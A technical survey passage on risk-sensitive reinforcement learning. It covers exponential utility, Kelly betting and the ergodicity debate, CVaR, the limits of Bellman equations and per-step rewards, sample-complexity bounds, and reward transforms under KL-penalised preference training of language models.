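For small β, a simpler formula shows what the objective penalises. The exponential of βG is roughly 1 + βG + β²G²/2. Averaging this, taking the logarithm with log(1 + x) ≈ x − x²/2, and dividing by β gives

E[G] + (β/2) Var[G]

The gamble's variance is 49.5², or about 2,450. At β = −0.001, the approximation gives 50.5 − 1.2 = 49.3, which matches the exact value. At β = −0.1, it gives −72, which can't be right because the gamble always pays at least 1. The approximation is accurate only when β times the spread of the returns is small.

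Exponential utility is also extremely sensitive to rare, large losses. At β = −0.001, it hardly changes the value of the gamble on 100 or 1, but it values the policy with the rare loss of 10,000 at about −1,160. A designer who sets β using only ordinary runs may get an agent that chooses its policy almost entirely to avoid rare losses.

A positive β makes the agent risk-seeking. At β = 0.1, a 1% chance of 100, with nothing otherwise, is worth 54, although its mean is 1, so the agent would choose it over a sure 50. Papers that minimise costs instead of maximising rewards often use the opposite sign for caution, so copying β from one of them can make an agent risk-seeking by mistake.

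### Protection against a wrong model

Exponential utility has a second interpretation, which has nothing to do with disliking spread. Let P be the probabilities of the possible runs according to the training model, and let Q be any other set of probabilities for the same runs. For negative β,

(1/β) log E[exp(βG)] = min over Q of { E_Q[G] + (1/|β|) KL(Q, P) }

Here E_Q is the average under Q, and KL(Q, P) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same measure of distance between probabilities that the KL penalty uses. We can read the right side as a game against an opponent who changes the probabilities to hurt the agent but is penalised for every departure from the model. The cautious agent then maximises its ordinary mean return under the probabilities this opponent chooses. A more negative β weakens the opponent's penalty, so the agent prepares for worse cases.

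At β = −0.01, the opponent's best move against the gamble is to lower the chance of 100 from 50% to 27%. The mean falls to 27.8, and the KL penalty is 0.109/0.01 = 10.9. Their sum is 38.7, the certainty equivalent in the table.

*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria* (Noorani, Mavridis and Baras, 2022) uses this equation to derive a guarantee. If the real world differs from the model by a KL divergence of at most ε, the policy's mean return there is at least its certainty equivalent minus ε/|β|. Suppose returns can't exceed 200, the certainty equivalent is 190 and ε/|β| is 10. The real-world mean is then at least 180, so at most 20% of runs can have a return of 100 or less. A higher share would pull the mean below 180 even if every other run reached 200.

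The opponent differs from a faulty simulator in two ways. Granados and Pacheco show that when a policy picks actions at random, the opponent changes the policy's action probabilities as well as the environment's transition probabilities. The opponent also can't introduce events that have zero probability under the model, because the KL penalty would be infinite, so an agent trained in a simulator where the floor is never wet gets no protection against wet floors.

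Noorani and colleagues tested robustness on Cart-Pole, the pole-balancing task from earlier, in runs of up to 200 steps. They trained agents with a pole length of 0.5 and tested them at lengths from 0.2 to 0.8, repeating the training with 10 random seeds. In one comparison, they used REINFORCE, an algorithm that updates the policy after each complete run, with β set to −0.1, 0 and 0.1. All three versions scored about the same at the training length. As the length moved away from 0.5, the risk-neutral agents' scores fell quickly, while the other two versions coped with a wider range of lengths. The risk-averse agents did best.

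The second comparison used an actor-critic method, in which another network predicts future reward so that the policy can update at every step. Compared with risk-neutral agents, risk-averse agents were again much more robust, and risk-seeking agents were slightly more robust. The risk-neutral agents also needed 5,000 training runs to reach a similar level of performance, while the others needed 2,000.

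These results support using a small negative β, but they don't confirm the explanation. An agent with a positive β plans for a world more favorable than the model, so by that explanation it shouldn't become more robust, but it did. Noorani and colleagues argue that the exponential also makes REINFORCE's updates less noisy, which could help for either sign of β. They chose the learning rates by looking at the learning curves, which makes small differences less reliable.

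The guarantee doesn't strictly apply to this test, either, because Cart-Pole's physics is deterministic. A pole of a different length moves in ways that have zero probability in the training model, which makes the KL divergence infinite and the bound uninformative.

### Bets that compound

Kelly arrived at the logarithm from a different problem. In his paper, a gambler learns the results of baseball games over a private wire before they become public and can still bet at even money. If the wire is always right, the gambler should bet everything each time. Suppose it is right only 60% of the time. Betting everything still gives the highest expected wealth, which grows by 20% per bet, but the chance of having any money left after ten bets is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

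Now suppose the gambler bets a fixed fraction ℓ of current wealth. Each win multiplies wealth by 1 + ℓ and each loss multiplies it by 1 − ℓ. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the law of large numbers applies. If q is the probability of winning, the average growth of log wealth per bet settles at

q log(1 + ℓ) + (1 − q) log(1 − ℓ)

This is largest when ℓ = 2q − 1. At q = 0.6, the gambler should bet 20% of current wealth each time, and wealth will typically grow by about 2% per bet. Kelly stressed that he used the logarithm because it turns repeated multiplication into addition, not because of the value the gambler attaches to money.

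Baumann and colleagues use a coin flip that adds 50% to the agent's wealth or removes 40%, with equal probability. An agent that starts with 100 and stakes everything for two rounds ends with 225, 90, 90 or 36, each equally likely. The mean is 110.25, but three of the four outcomes are losses.

Mean wealth grows by 5% per round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. Over many rounds, though, about half the tosses are heads, so wealth typically shrinks by about 5% per round (√(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949). After 1,000 rounds, the mean is around 10²³, but the chance of having more than the original 100 is about 1 in 7,000.

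If the agent stakes only a fraction x of its wealth, the typical factor per round becomes

√((1 + 0.5x)(1 − 0.4x)) = √(1 + 0.1x − 0.2x²)

The expression under the root is largest when 0.1 − 0.4x = 0, so the agent should stake a quarter.

| Stake | Growth of the mean per round | Typical growth per round | Median wealth after 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5% | −5.1% | Almost zero |
| Half | 2.5% | 0% | 100 |
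| A quarter | 1.25% | 0.62% | About 50,000 |
| A tenth | 0.5% | 0.40% | About 5,400 |

Pooling wealth changes the best stake. If three agents toss separate coins, stake everything, and share their wealth equally after each round, their typical growth is about +1.6% per round, and it approaches the full 5% as more agents join. The case for the logarithm therefore depends on whether gains compound and whether each agent bears the results of its own bets alone.

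### Learning the curve from data

Baumann and colleagues used PPO to train an agent to choose the stake in this game. When the reward was the change in wealth, as is usual, the agent learned to stake too much. They then used the change in the logarithm of wealth as the reward. Over a run, these changes add up to the logarithm of final wealth minus a constant, so this reward is a total transform even though the agent receives it in steps.

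A designer may not know in advance that wealth compounds, but a program can learn a suitable curve from data. It records a run and measures how the typical size of a change in the return depends on the return so far. It then builds a curve whose slope is 1 divided by that size, so that changes in the transformed return are about equally large whatever the return so far. In the coin game with everything staked, a typical change is about 0.45 times current wealth. A curve with slope 1/(0.45 × wealth) is a scaled logarithm, so the method should recover Kelly's answer.

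After training, they ran each policy 100 times for 1,000 rounds:

| Reward used in training | Median final wealth | Mean final wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Change in wealth | 0.00025 | 115 |
| Change in log wealth | 5,645 | 15,883 |
| Change in the learned curve | 17,517 | 956,884 |

The first agent also had the lowest mean, but only because 100 runs were too few to include its rare, very large wins. Over a million runs, its mean was about 48,000, compared with 15,883 for the second agent. The second agent's results are close to what a constant stake of 10% would give, so PPO learned a more cautious policy than the one that is optimal under the logarithm. In some training runs it stopped betting.

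With exponential utility and a negative β, the agents always learned to stake nothing. This is because exponential utility penalises a loss of 40 equally whether the agent has 100 or a million, so the best stake is a fixed amount of money, about 0.25/|β| in this game. At β = −0.01, that is 25, which is a quarter of 100 but only a fortieth of 1,000. At β = −1, it is 0.25, or practically nothing. Exponential utility suits returns that add up, but when returns compound, using it sacrifices most of the growth.

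Baumann and colleagues ran two further tests with REINFORCE, learning a new curve from each run. On Cart-Pole, they trained agents with a pole length of 0.5 and runs of 100 steps, then tested them with a pole length of 1 and runs of 200 steps. The learned curve helped slightly. On Reacher, where a jointed arm must reach a target, they lengthened one part of the arm from 1 to 1.5. Agents trained with the curve adapted, while ordinary agents ended close to the minimum return.

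This is weak evidence because each method had only five training runs. It's also unclear why the curve helped on Cart-Pole, where every step adds exactly 1 to the return. The changes in return are already equal, so the learned curve should be a straight line.

### Is the logarithm the right aim for everyone?

Kelly showed that a gambler who maximises growth will, with probability one, eventually get ahead of anyone who bets a different fixed fraction of their wealth, and stay ahead. Samuelson (1971), in *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences of Investing*, argued that this doesn't mean every rational person with a long horizon should maximise the logarithm of wealth.

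The coin game provides a counterexample. Suppose someone values wealth by its square root, which is less cautious than the logarithm. The average square root of wealth is multiplied by

½√(1 + 0.5x) + ½√(1 − 0.4x)

in each round, and this is largest at x = 0.5. The number of rounds makes no difference, because the same factor applies every time. This person should stake half for one round or for a million, and never moves closer to Kelly's quarter.

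After 1,000 rounds, the person who stakes a quarter has about a 96% chance of being ahead of the person who stakes half. But by the square-root standard, staking half is equivalent to a sure 25 million, and staking a quarter to a sure 1.1 million. The person who stakes half rarely comes out ahead, but wins so much in those runs that they outweigh all the others. Samuelson's *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (2011), a reprint of a 1979 essay, opens by conceding that the log maximiser will very probably finish ahead. He denied only that this should override a person's own taste for risk.

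Kelly similarly conceded that if the game stops after a set number of bets, the best stake depends on how the gambler values being broke compared with having a fortune. He also proved his result only against rival gamblers who always bet the same fraction in the same circumstances.

Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections*, accepts the objections as theoretically correct but defends the Kelly strategy in practice because it maximises median wealth and minimises the time needed to reach large goals. Ziemba also notes that maximising the logarithm of wealth can require enormous bets when the odds look very good. At even money and a 99% chance of winning, Kelly's formula gives a bet of 98% of current wealth. If the true chance is 85%, repeatedly betting that fraction shrinks wealth in the long run. An agent that overestimates its odds can therefore ruin itself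 even if it applies the formula correctly.

A more recent dispute is about why to use the logarithm. A quantity is ergodic if its average over many parallel runs equals its average over time in one long run. Wealth in the coin game isn't ergodic, because the average over runs grows rapidly while wealth in almost every single run falls toward zero. The physicist Ole Peters and his collaborators have built a research programme, which they call ergodicity economics, on this difference.

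In *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox*, Peters points out that logarithmic utility, Daniel Bernoulli's eighteenth-century idea about how people value money, is mathematically the same as long-run growth. Bernoulli also accepted a square-root utility, which has no such interpretation. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018), by Peters and Adamou, argues that people who maximise expected utility are certain to lose utility over time unless their utility function matches the way their wealth grows. The person who stakes everything on the coin to maximise mean wealth is an example.

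An economist can answer that expected utility theory weighs all possible runs, including the rare ones, by how much the person values them, and was not meant to guarantee a good result in almost every run. *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience* (Toda, 2023) makes a different objection, that ergodicity economics produces too few falsifiable predictions.

Toda compares the two theories on the choice between shares and a safe asset. In the standard model, the best share of wealth to invest is

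(expected return on shares − safe return) / (k × variance of share returns)

where k measures the investor's aversion to risk. Maximising growth gives the same formula with k fixed at 1. If shares return 7% on average with a standard deviation of 20%, and the safe asset returns 2%, a growth maximiser invests 125% of wealth in shares, using borrowed money. An investor with k = 4 invests 31%.

Toda agrees that this prediction is testable. But the growth rule does not solve an ordinary problem such as how much to spend and save over a working life, and Toda sees little progress towards a solution since Peters's 2011 paper.

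In a direct experiment, *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, Meder and colleagues found that people chose roughly as if they had logarithmic utility when gains multiplied, and roughly linear utility when gains added up. Maximising growth predicts this change, while a fixed utility function doesn't. Toda notes that other economists have criticised the study.

Much of this dispute doesn't matter to a designer. Both sides recommend the same stake to someone who wants the fastest long-run growth, and a program has no tastes of its own to respect or correct. Baumann and colleagues see it as an advantage that the ergodic argument doesn't rely on psychology, since it then applies to machines. But the designer still has to decide whether typical growth is the goal, and knowing how wealth evolves isn't enough to decide that.

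### Other measures of risk

Some designers replace exponential utility with a simpler summary of the returns. Mean-variance objectives use the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Other objectives use a quantile of the return, as Ma and Yu did. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return in the worst runs, such as the worst 10%. The table applies these measures to the gamble that returns 100 or 1 and to the policy that returns 12 but loses 10,000 in one run out of 10,000.

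| Measure | Gamble (alternative: sure 40) | Rare disaster (alternative: sure 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 50.5 | 11.0 |
| Exponential utility, β = −0.01 | 38.7 | −9,079 |
| Mean − 0.005 × variance | 38.2 | −39 |
| 10% quantile | 1 | 12 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 1 | 2.0 |

The quantile isn't affected by the disaster, because fewer than 10% of runs end in one. CVaR includes it, since the average of the worst 10% covers every disastrous run. But CVaR doesn't depend on how good the outcomes above its cutoff are, so it would give the gamble the same value if the prize were a million instead of 100.

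With a large enough penalty, mean-variance also ranks a sure 0 above a gamble that pays either 1 or 100, as the value of −72 showed, although the gamble is better in every case. This happens because variance penalizes returns above the mean as much as returns equally far below it. Exponential utility never produces this ranking, because raising any possible return raises its value.

Another family of methods gives positive and negative prediction errors different weights. In Q-learning, the prediction error is the new target minus the old estimate. Mihatsch and Neuneier proposed in 2002 to multiply positive errors by 1 − κ and negative errors by 1 + κ, where κ lies between −1 and 1. If κ is positive, a negative error moves the estimate more than a positive error of the same size. For the gamble on 100 or 1, the estimate settles at 50.5 − 49.5κ, where the weighted errors cancel on average.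 The agent switches to the sure 40 when κ exceeds about 0.21. Unlike β, κ doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards, because multiplying every reward by ten also multiplies every estimate by ten.

Shen and colleagues extended this idea to a wide class of increasing curves and proved that Q-learning with a table of values still converges. They compared the method with human behaviour in an investment game, which 30 young adults played for 80 rounds. In each round, players decided three times how much to invest in a stock, from 0 to 3 euros, and each choice affected which stock they saw next. Investing 2 or 3 euros every time led to the path with the highest average return, 90 per round. Investing 0 or 1 every time led to an average loss of 9.75, with less variation.

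Seventeen people mostly followed the best path, six mostly followed the losing one, and seven had no clear preference. Shen and colleagues fitted several learning rules to these choices, using a score that penalises extra parameters. Applying a curve to prediction errors improved the score by 500 points over ordinary Q-learning, while applying the same kind of curve to the rewards improved it by only 23. Most participants behaved as if they were risk-averse about good surprises and risk-seeking about bad ones, which is consistent with prospect theory. Brain scans also showed activity in several regions during the game that matched the risk-sensitive value estimates, but not those of ordinary Q-learning.

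The experiment is evidence about how people learn, but it gives no reason to build agents that learn the same way. In this game, consistent caution lost money on average.

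## Can ordinary algorithms optimise a transformed total?

A risk-sensitive objective defines the best policy but doesn't provide a way to find it. Most standard algorithms, including Q-learning, use the Bellman equation, which relies on adding rewards together. If an agent has already earned 1,000, its expected return is 1,000 plus the average of its future rewards. The 1,000 is the same for every action, so the agent can ignore it when choosing, and the algorithm needs only one set of values per state.

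The logarithm of the total doesn't split up like this. In the table, the earlier choice between a sure 40 and a gamble on 100 or 1 is the last step of an undiscounted run. The entries are certainty equivalents of the final total under the logarithm and under exponential utility with β = −0.01.

| Already earned | Logarithm: sure 40 | Logarithm: gamble | Exponential: sure 40 | Exponential: gamble |
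|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 10 | 40 | 38.7 |
| 1,000 | 1,040 | 1,049.3 | 1,040 | 1,038.7 |

As before, the better choice under the logarithm depends on what the agent has already earned, which the state doesn't record. A program that works backwards from the last step compares 40 with 10 and picks the sure 40 regardless of past earnings.

Giving the agent a reward equal to the logarithm of its total at the end of the run doesn't solve the problem. Suppose half the runs reach the choice with 1,000 and half with nothing. Q-learning then estimates an average score of 5.32 for the sure 40 and 4.63 for the gamble, so the agent never gambles.

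### The exponential exception

Exponential utility gives the same choice in both rows of the table, because the exponential turns a sum into a product:

exp(β(r₀ + r₁ + r₂)) = exp(βr₀) × exp(βr₁) × exp(βr₂)

Past rewards multiply the score of every available action by the same positive factor. Taking the logarithm and dividing by β turns that factor back into an added constant, so the agent can ignore the past again. Without discounting, the Bellman equation becomes

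Q*(s, a) = (1/β) log E[ exp( β( R(s, a, s′) + max Q*(s′, a′) ) ) ]

For example, suppose a coin toss leads either to the choice above or to the end of the run with nothing. At β = −0.01 the choice is worth 40, so the toss is worth −100 × log(½e^(−0.4) + ½) = 18.0, a little less than its mean of 20. To calculate this, the program uses only the next state's value of 40, regardless of how the agent would earn it.

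Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, proved that this exception is essentially the only one. They studied dynamic programming, which means solving a known decision problem backwards with a Bellman equation, in undiscounted tasks with a fixed number of steps. Among objectives that vary continuously with the distribution of returns, dynamic programming can exactly optimise only the mean, exponential utility and objectives that rank policies the same way as one of these. This remains true even if the algorithm stores the whole distribution of future returns for each state, as distributional reinforcement learning does.

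The proof uses two properties that the objective must have. The first is that adding the same amount to two gambles never reverses their order. The logarithm lacks this property, since adding 1,000 can reverse the order. The second property, independence, is that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble never reverses their order.

CVaR, the average of the worst runs, fails the independence test. Suppose a coin toss either gives 1,000 and ends the run or leads to the choice between the sure 40 and the gamble, and the objective is the average of the worse half of runs. At the choice, the sure 40 is better because the worse half of the gamble's outcomes give only 1. But from the start of the run, the worse half consists of exactly those runs that reach the choice, and the gamble is better because it averages 50.5 across them. The right action therefore depends on what would have happened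 if the coin had landed the other way.

Evaluating a fixed policy is easier than finding the best one. For example, the average squared return follows a recursion because (r + G)² = r² + 2rG + G², where r is the next reward and G is the return after it. A program can therefore compute the variance of a given policy's return exactly by tracking the averages of G and G², but it can't use the same recursion to find the policy with the best trade-off between mean and variance.

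Even the exponential exception fails when rewards are discounted. After h steps, the remaining rewards are multiplied by γʰ, which has the same effect as replacing β with βγʰ. With β = −0.02 and γ = 0.9, an agent should refuse the gamble at the start of a run but accept it after eight steps. Marthe and colleagues note that dynamic programming can still find the best policy, but the policy has to depend on the time as well as the state.

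Some researchers change the objective instead. Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning*, study a version that takes a certainty equivalent at every step:

Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ (1/β) log E[ exp( β max Q*(s′, a′) ) ]

This version always has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. But it no longer measures the risk of the total return, so its optimal policy may differ from the one under ordinary exponential utility.

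### Recording what the agent has earned

The general remedy is to include the accumulated reward in the state. Marthe and colleagues trace it to Bäuerle and Ott, who used it for CVaR in 2011, and Bäuerle and Rieder, who used it for other objectives in 2014. Reaching the choice with nothing and reaching it with 1,000 become different states, so the agent can act differently in each.

If the state includes the reward accumulated so far, c, the designer can optimise a function f of the total by replacing each reward r with f(c + r) − f(c). In an undiscounted task, these new rewards add up to f(total) − f(0) over a run. With f(x) = log(1 + x), an agent that has accumulated nothing gets 3.71 for the sure 40 and an average of 2.65 for the gamble. An agent that has accumulated 1,000 gets 0.039 for the sure 40 and an average of 0.048 for the gamble. Ordinary Q-learning can therefore learn to take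 the sure 40 in the first case and the gamble in the second. Baumann and colleagues used the same method when they rewarded changes in the logarithm of wealth.

The size of the table is a much larger problem. A task with 100 states, 100 steps and whole-number rewards from 0 to 10 has 1,001 possible totals, so a table with a row for every combination of state, total so far and steps left needs about 10 million rows. With discounting or fractional rewards, different runs rarely reach the same total, and the number of possible totals can multiply at every step.

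*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2025) limits this growth by rounding. Its method also handles several kinds of reward at once, where a nonlinear objective can matter even without risk. In the paper's example, a taxi has three time steps left and can serve three rides in neighbourhood A, two in B, or one in each. To balance the two fairly, a designer could maximise the product of the ride counts, which favours one ride in each. No weighted sum of the counts favours that option, because either three rides in A or two in B will score higher whatever the weights.

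Without discounting, their version of the Bellman equation is

V(s, c, t) = max over a of E[ V(s′, c + r, t − 1) ]

where t is the number of steps left and V(s, c, 0) = f(c). The program applies the curve only at the end of the run. After each step it rounds the accumulated reward down to a point on a grid, so that it has to store values for only a limited number of totals.

Peng and colleagues proved that, if the curve is smooth, a fine enough grid brings the result as close to the optimum as the designer wants, but the grid may have to be very fine. Rounding can lose up to one grid spacing at each step, so over 100 steps, with a curve no steeper than 1, a spacing of 0.001 keeps the error below 0.1. If each reward is at most 1, the grid then has 100,000 levels of accumulated reward, or more than 10 billion combinations of levels with two kinds of reward.

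The experiments used a spacing of 1, far coarser than the guarantee requires. They compared the algorithm with four others on two grid-world tasks: serving several queues of taxi passengers fairly, and collecting resources while avoiding enemies. The algorithm had the highest average score in 19 of 22 comparisons. With five queues, it scored 2.31 on the geometric mean of the rewards, compared with 1.18 for the best alternative. The coarse spacing may explain the three comparisons it lost, all with two or three queues. Both environments were deterministic, so the experiments test fairness between objectives but not risk aversion.

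*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) combines the accumulated reward with distributional learning. The method stores the distribution of future returns for each state and accumulated reward. It then picks the action whose distribution scores best after adding the reward already earned. In undiscounted tasks with a fixed number of steps, this can optimise the average of f(total) for any curve f. In discounted tasks, it works only if multiplying all totals by γ never reverses a preference, which rules out log(1 + x). Bäuerle and Rieder avoided that restriction by also recording the current discount.

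The method can also optimise CVaR, with the help of a target b. For the worst fraction τ of runs, CVaR equals the highest value, over all choices of b, of

b − (1/τ) × (average shortfall below b)

For a fixed target b, the average shortfall is the average of a curve applied to the total, so dynamic programming can minimise it. In the coin-toss example, where τ is one half, suppose b = 100. An agent that reaches the choice then has an average shortfall of 49.5 if it gambles and 60 if it takes the sure 40, so it correctly gambles. The algorithm still has to search over b to find the best target.

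Ávila Pires and colleagues tested the approach with a neural network by training agents to achieve a requested score in the Atari game Pong, rather than win by as much as possible. Each trained agent could handle different requests, because changing its initial "accumulated reward" changes how much it still has to score. For requested discounted scores from −4 to 2, the average scores were within 0.25 of the target. For a requested score of 4, the average was only 2.26, probably because the training data contained too few high scores.

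They kept the games to 25 seconds because discounting left later points with little influence on the result. They also reused each stored piece of play with many different accumulated rewards, which is legitimate because the score doesn't affect how the ball moves. Without this reuse, they could not reproduce the results.

In a small grid world, their agents also had to choose between a safe exit worth 1 and an exit worth 3 surrounded by squares that gave a reward of −2 half the time. Agents set to maximise the average return over a small fraction of runs, the worst ones, chose the safe exit, and agents set closer to the plain mean took the risk more often. Some runs earned nothing, a poor result at any level of caution, because errors in the estimated target left the agent indifferent between all its actions, so it moved at random.

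Algorithms that score complete runs, such as REINFORCE, don't need a Bellman equation, so they can use f(G) in place of G. The policy still needs the accumulated reward as an input if the best action depends on it. Granados and Pacheco also point out that updates based on whole runs are very noisy.

### Learning from samples

Even exponential utility, which has its own Bellman equation, is difficult to learn from experience. The equation takes the logarithm of an average over next states, but a learner observes only one next state at a time. For a single outcome x, the formula (1/β) log exp(βx) returns x. A learner that applies it to each sample and averages the results therefore values the gamble on 100 or 1 at 50.5, the plain mean, with no adjustment for risk. If it instead averages the exponentials of two samples before taking the logarithm, with β = −0.01, the result is 44.6 on average,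 still well above the correct 38.7.

The solution is to average first and take the logarithm afterwards, as van Seijen and colleagues did for a different purpose. The learner estimates Z = exp(βQ), which is an ordinary average, and converts it back to Q when needed. But Z can be too large or too small for a computer to store. If the return is 200 and β is 1, Z is about 10⁸⁷, while the usual 32-bit format holds numbers only up to about 3 × 10³⁸. If β is −1, Z is about 10⁻⁸⁷, which the same format rounds to zero. It also rounds Z to zero for a return of 150, so the learner can't distinguish the two returns.

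Granados and Pacheco demonstrated this on CartPole, the pole-balancing task, by training a network to predict Z with β set to −1, −0.1, 0.1 and 1. The predictions and gradients were almost zero for the negative values, and orders of magnitude larger than those of an ordinary deep Q-network for the positive ones. The agent learned an optimal policy in only one of the four settings. Values of β that are large in magnitude also cause problems without a neural network. In a 10 × 10 grid with a cliff, an agent that stored its values in a table could not reach the goal at β = −10.

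Their remedy is for the network to output log Z instead of Z. Training still compares exponentials, so the averaging happens before the logarithm. If x is the network's output and y is the target on the same scale, each update contains the factor eˣ(eˣ − eʸ), which can overflow. They rewrite it as

e^(x + max(x, y)) × f(x, y)

where f always lies between −1 and 1. At x = 200 and y = 199, for example, f is 0.63. Only the exponential in front can overflow, so the program subtracts a constant from its exponent to normalise the batch, and clips extreme values. With this change, the agent learned optimal policies in all four CartPole settings.

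Granados and Pacheco then built a full actor-critic algorithm, rsEAC, and tested it on simulated bodies with a "risky region" where the reward contained random noise. On a pendulum task, rsEAC agents with β = −1 avoided the region and agents with β = 1 sought it out, and both got high returns. An earlier actor-critic method by Noorani and colleagues became unstable and got low returns. On three harder tasks (Swimmer, HalfCheetah and Ant), rsEAC mostly stayed out of the risky region and got higher returns than the earlier method on all three. Its final performance was similar to that of MVPI, a method that penalises variation in the rewards, except on Ant, where rsEAC did better.

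In the three harder tasks, the noise averaged zero and the body could earn as much reward by moving the other way. The results therefore show that the agent can detect and avoid risk, but not how well it weighs risk against a higher average return. Granados and Pacheco acknowledge that exponentials may still cause instability in some settings and that designers have to tune β for each task.

Better numerical methods can't remove the need for data. Suppose a policy returns 100 in almost every run, but 0 in one run out of 22,000. The failures lower the mean by less than 0.005, but at β = −0.1 they lower the certainty equivalent by 6.9, to 93.1. An agent needs tens of thousands of runs to find out whether such failures happen. If the usual return is 200, a failure with a probability of one in 485 million has the same effect. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with |β| times the return.

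Fei, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning: Near-Optimal Risk-Sample Tradeoff in Regret*, proved that no algorithm can avoid this kind of growth in the worst case. They measured regret, the total shortfall from the optimal policy over all training runs, in tasks with H steps per run and rewards between 0 and 1. Any algorithm's worst-case regret is at least proportional to

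((e^(|β|H/2) − 1)/|β|) × √(T log T)

where T is the total number of steps in training. The exponential factor isn't an effect of units, because the certainty equivalent always lies between 0 and H. Dividing the rewards by 10 doesn't help either, since keeping the same preferences would then mean multiplying β by 10.

*Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification* (Essakine and Vernade, 2026) later gave a more exact result, showing that the number of runs needed to find a nearly optimal policy grows as e^(|β|G), where G here is the largest return that any run could produce. The best earlier method had twice this exponent, which in the example above raises the exponential factor from 22,000 to 485 million. Using the largest return instead of the number of steps also makes this factor much smaller for some long tasks. At |β| = 0.1, a game with 1,000 steps but at most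 5 points has a factor of only 1.6.

For the discounted version that takes a certainty equivalent at every step, Mortensen and Talebi (2025) proved in *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* that the data needed must also grow exponentially in 1/(1 − γ) in the worst case. Bahrami and colleagues then showed that an existing algorithm with access to a simulator achieves the lowest possible exponent, |β|/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99 and |β| = 0.1, this exponent again gives a factor of about 22,000. All these lower bounds come from tasks built to be hard, where rare events decide which policy is best, so many practical tasks will need less data.

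### What a per-step reward can't express

In general, a designer can't avoid special algorithms by finding a new reward R′(s, a, s′) that makes an ordinary agent behave as if it maximised the logarithm of the total. Under any reward of this form, the comparison between two actions in a state doesn't depend on the past. The choice between the sure 40 and the gamble is a counterexample, because the logarithm makes the sure 40 strictly better for an agent with nothing and the gamble strictly better for an agent with 1,000, while R′ must rank the two options the same way for both agents.

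In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (2023), Skalse and Abate concluded more broadly that ordinary rewards can't express most risk-sensitive objectives.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, a 2023 paper by Bowling and colleagues, gives the exact conditions under which rewards can express a preference between gambles over whole runs. The preference must satisfy the four standard axioms of expected utility, which include independence, and one further condition about time. Without discounting, this condition requires that, for any opening step and any two continuations A and B, a coin toss between "the opening step, then A" and "B alone" is exactly as good as a coin toss between "the opening step, then B" and "A alone".

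Suppose the opening step gives a reward of 1,000, A gives 40 and B gives 0. The two gambles in the condition are then an even chance of 1,040 or 0 and an even chance of 1,000 or 40. Both average 520, so they are equally good for an agent that maximises expected return. Under exponential utility with β = −0.01, however, their certainty equivalents are 69.3 and 109.3, so the second is better. So although exponential utility has a Bellman equation, no per-step reward reproduces all its preferences. In a single known environment, a designer could still reward the actions that are best under exponential utility, but would have to work out those actions first.

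Adding the accumulated reward c to the state lets rewards express more objectives, as the example of rewarding each step with f(c + r) − f(c) showed. Ávila Pires and colleagues extended Bowling and colleagues' result to this larger state. They found that rewards can still express an objective only if it is the average of some curve f applied to the total and, in discounted tasks, only if multiplying all totals by γ never reverses a preference.

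A strict rule that the return must never be negative remains out of reach as an objective. Under this rule, a policy with a 1% chance of a negative return is as unacceptable as one whose return is always negative, whereas the average of a curve applied to the return would distinguish between them. Distributional dynamic programming can still find a policy that obeys the rule, if one exists, in undiscounted tasks with a fixed number of steps.

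## How do reward transformations affect language models trained on human preferences?

Text generation by a language model is a simple Markov decision process. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the state as the prompt plus the text so far, and the action as the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Each action adds its token to the text, so the only randomness is in the model's choice of tokens. Usually the only reward is a score for the finished answer, and γ is 1. The return is then equal to that score, so a per-reward transform is the same as a total transform.

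Applying an increasing function to the reward can change a language model's best policy, even though the environment involves no chance, because developers usually subtract a KL penalty from the reward. Without the penalty, the function should not change the best policy, since the answer with the highest score keeps the highest score.

### Scores from comparisons

Developers typically train the reward model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person has marked the better one. Most use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns a difference in scores into a probability:

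P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the answers, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the sigmoid function. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 2 gives 88%, and a lead of 4.6 gives 99%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

Human preferences between answers to the same prompt determine only the differences between those answers' scores. If the reward model added 10 to the score of every answer to one prompt, it would predict the same choices. An answer that scores 3 on one prompt may therefore be as good as an answer that scores 13 on another.

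### The best policy under a KL penalty

Let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives answer y to a certain prompt, and π(y) the probability after training. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the trained model's answers, so training maximises

E[ r(y) − α log( π(y)/π₀(y) ) ]

The best policy multiplies each starting probability by an exponential of the score:

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/α) / Z

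Z is the sum of π₀(y) exp(r(y)/α) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To prove the formula, solve it for the score, which gives r(y) = α log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + α log Z. Substituting this into the objective cancels π₀ and leaves

α log Z − α KL(π, π*)

Only the second term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are the same, so the maximum is at π = π*. The maximum value, α log Z, is the certainty equivalent of the starting model's scores under exponential utility with β = 1/α. Since β is positive, rare and very high scores have a large influence on this value.

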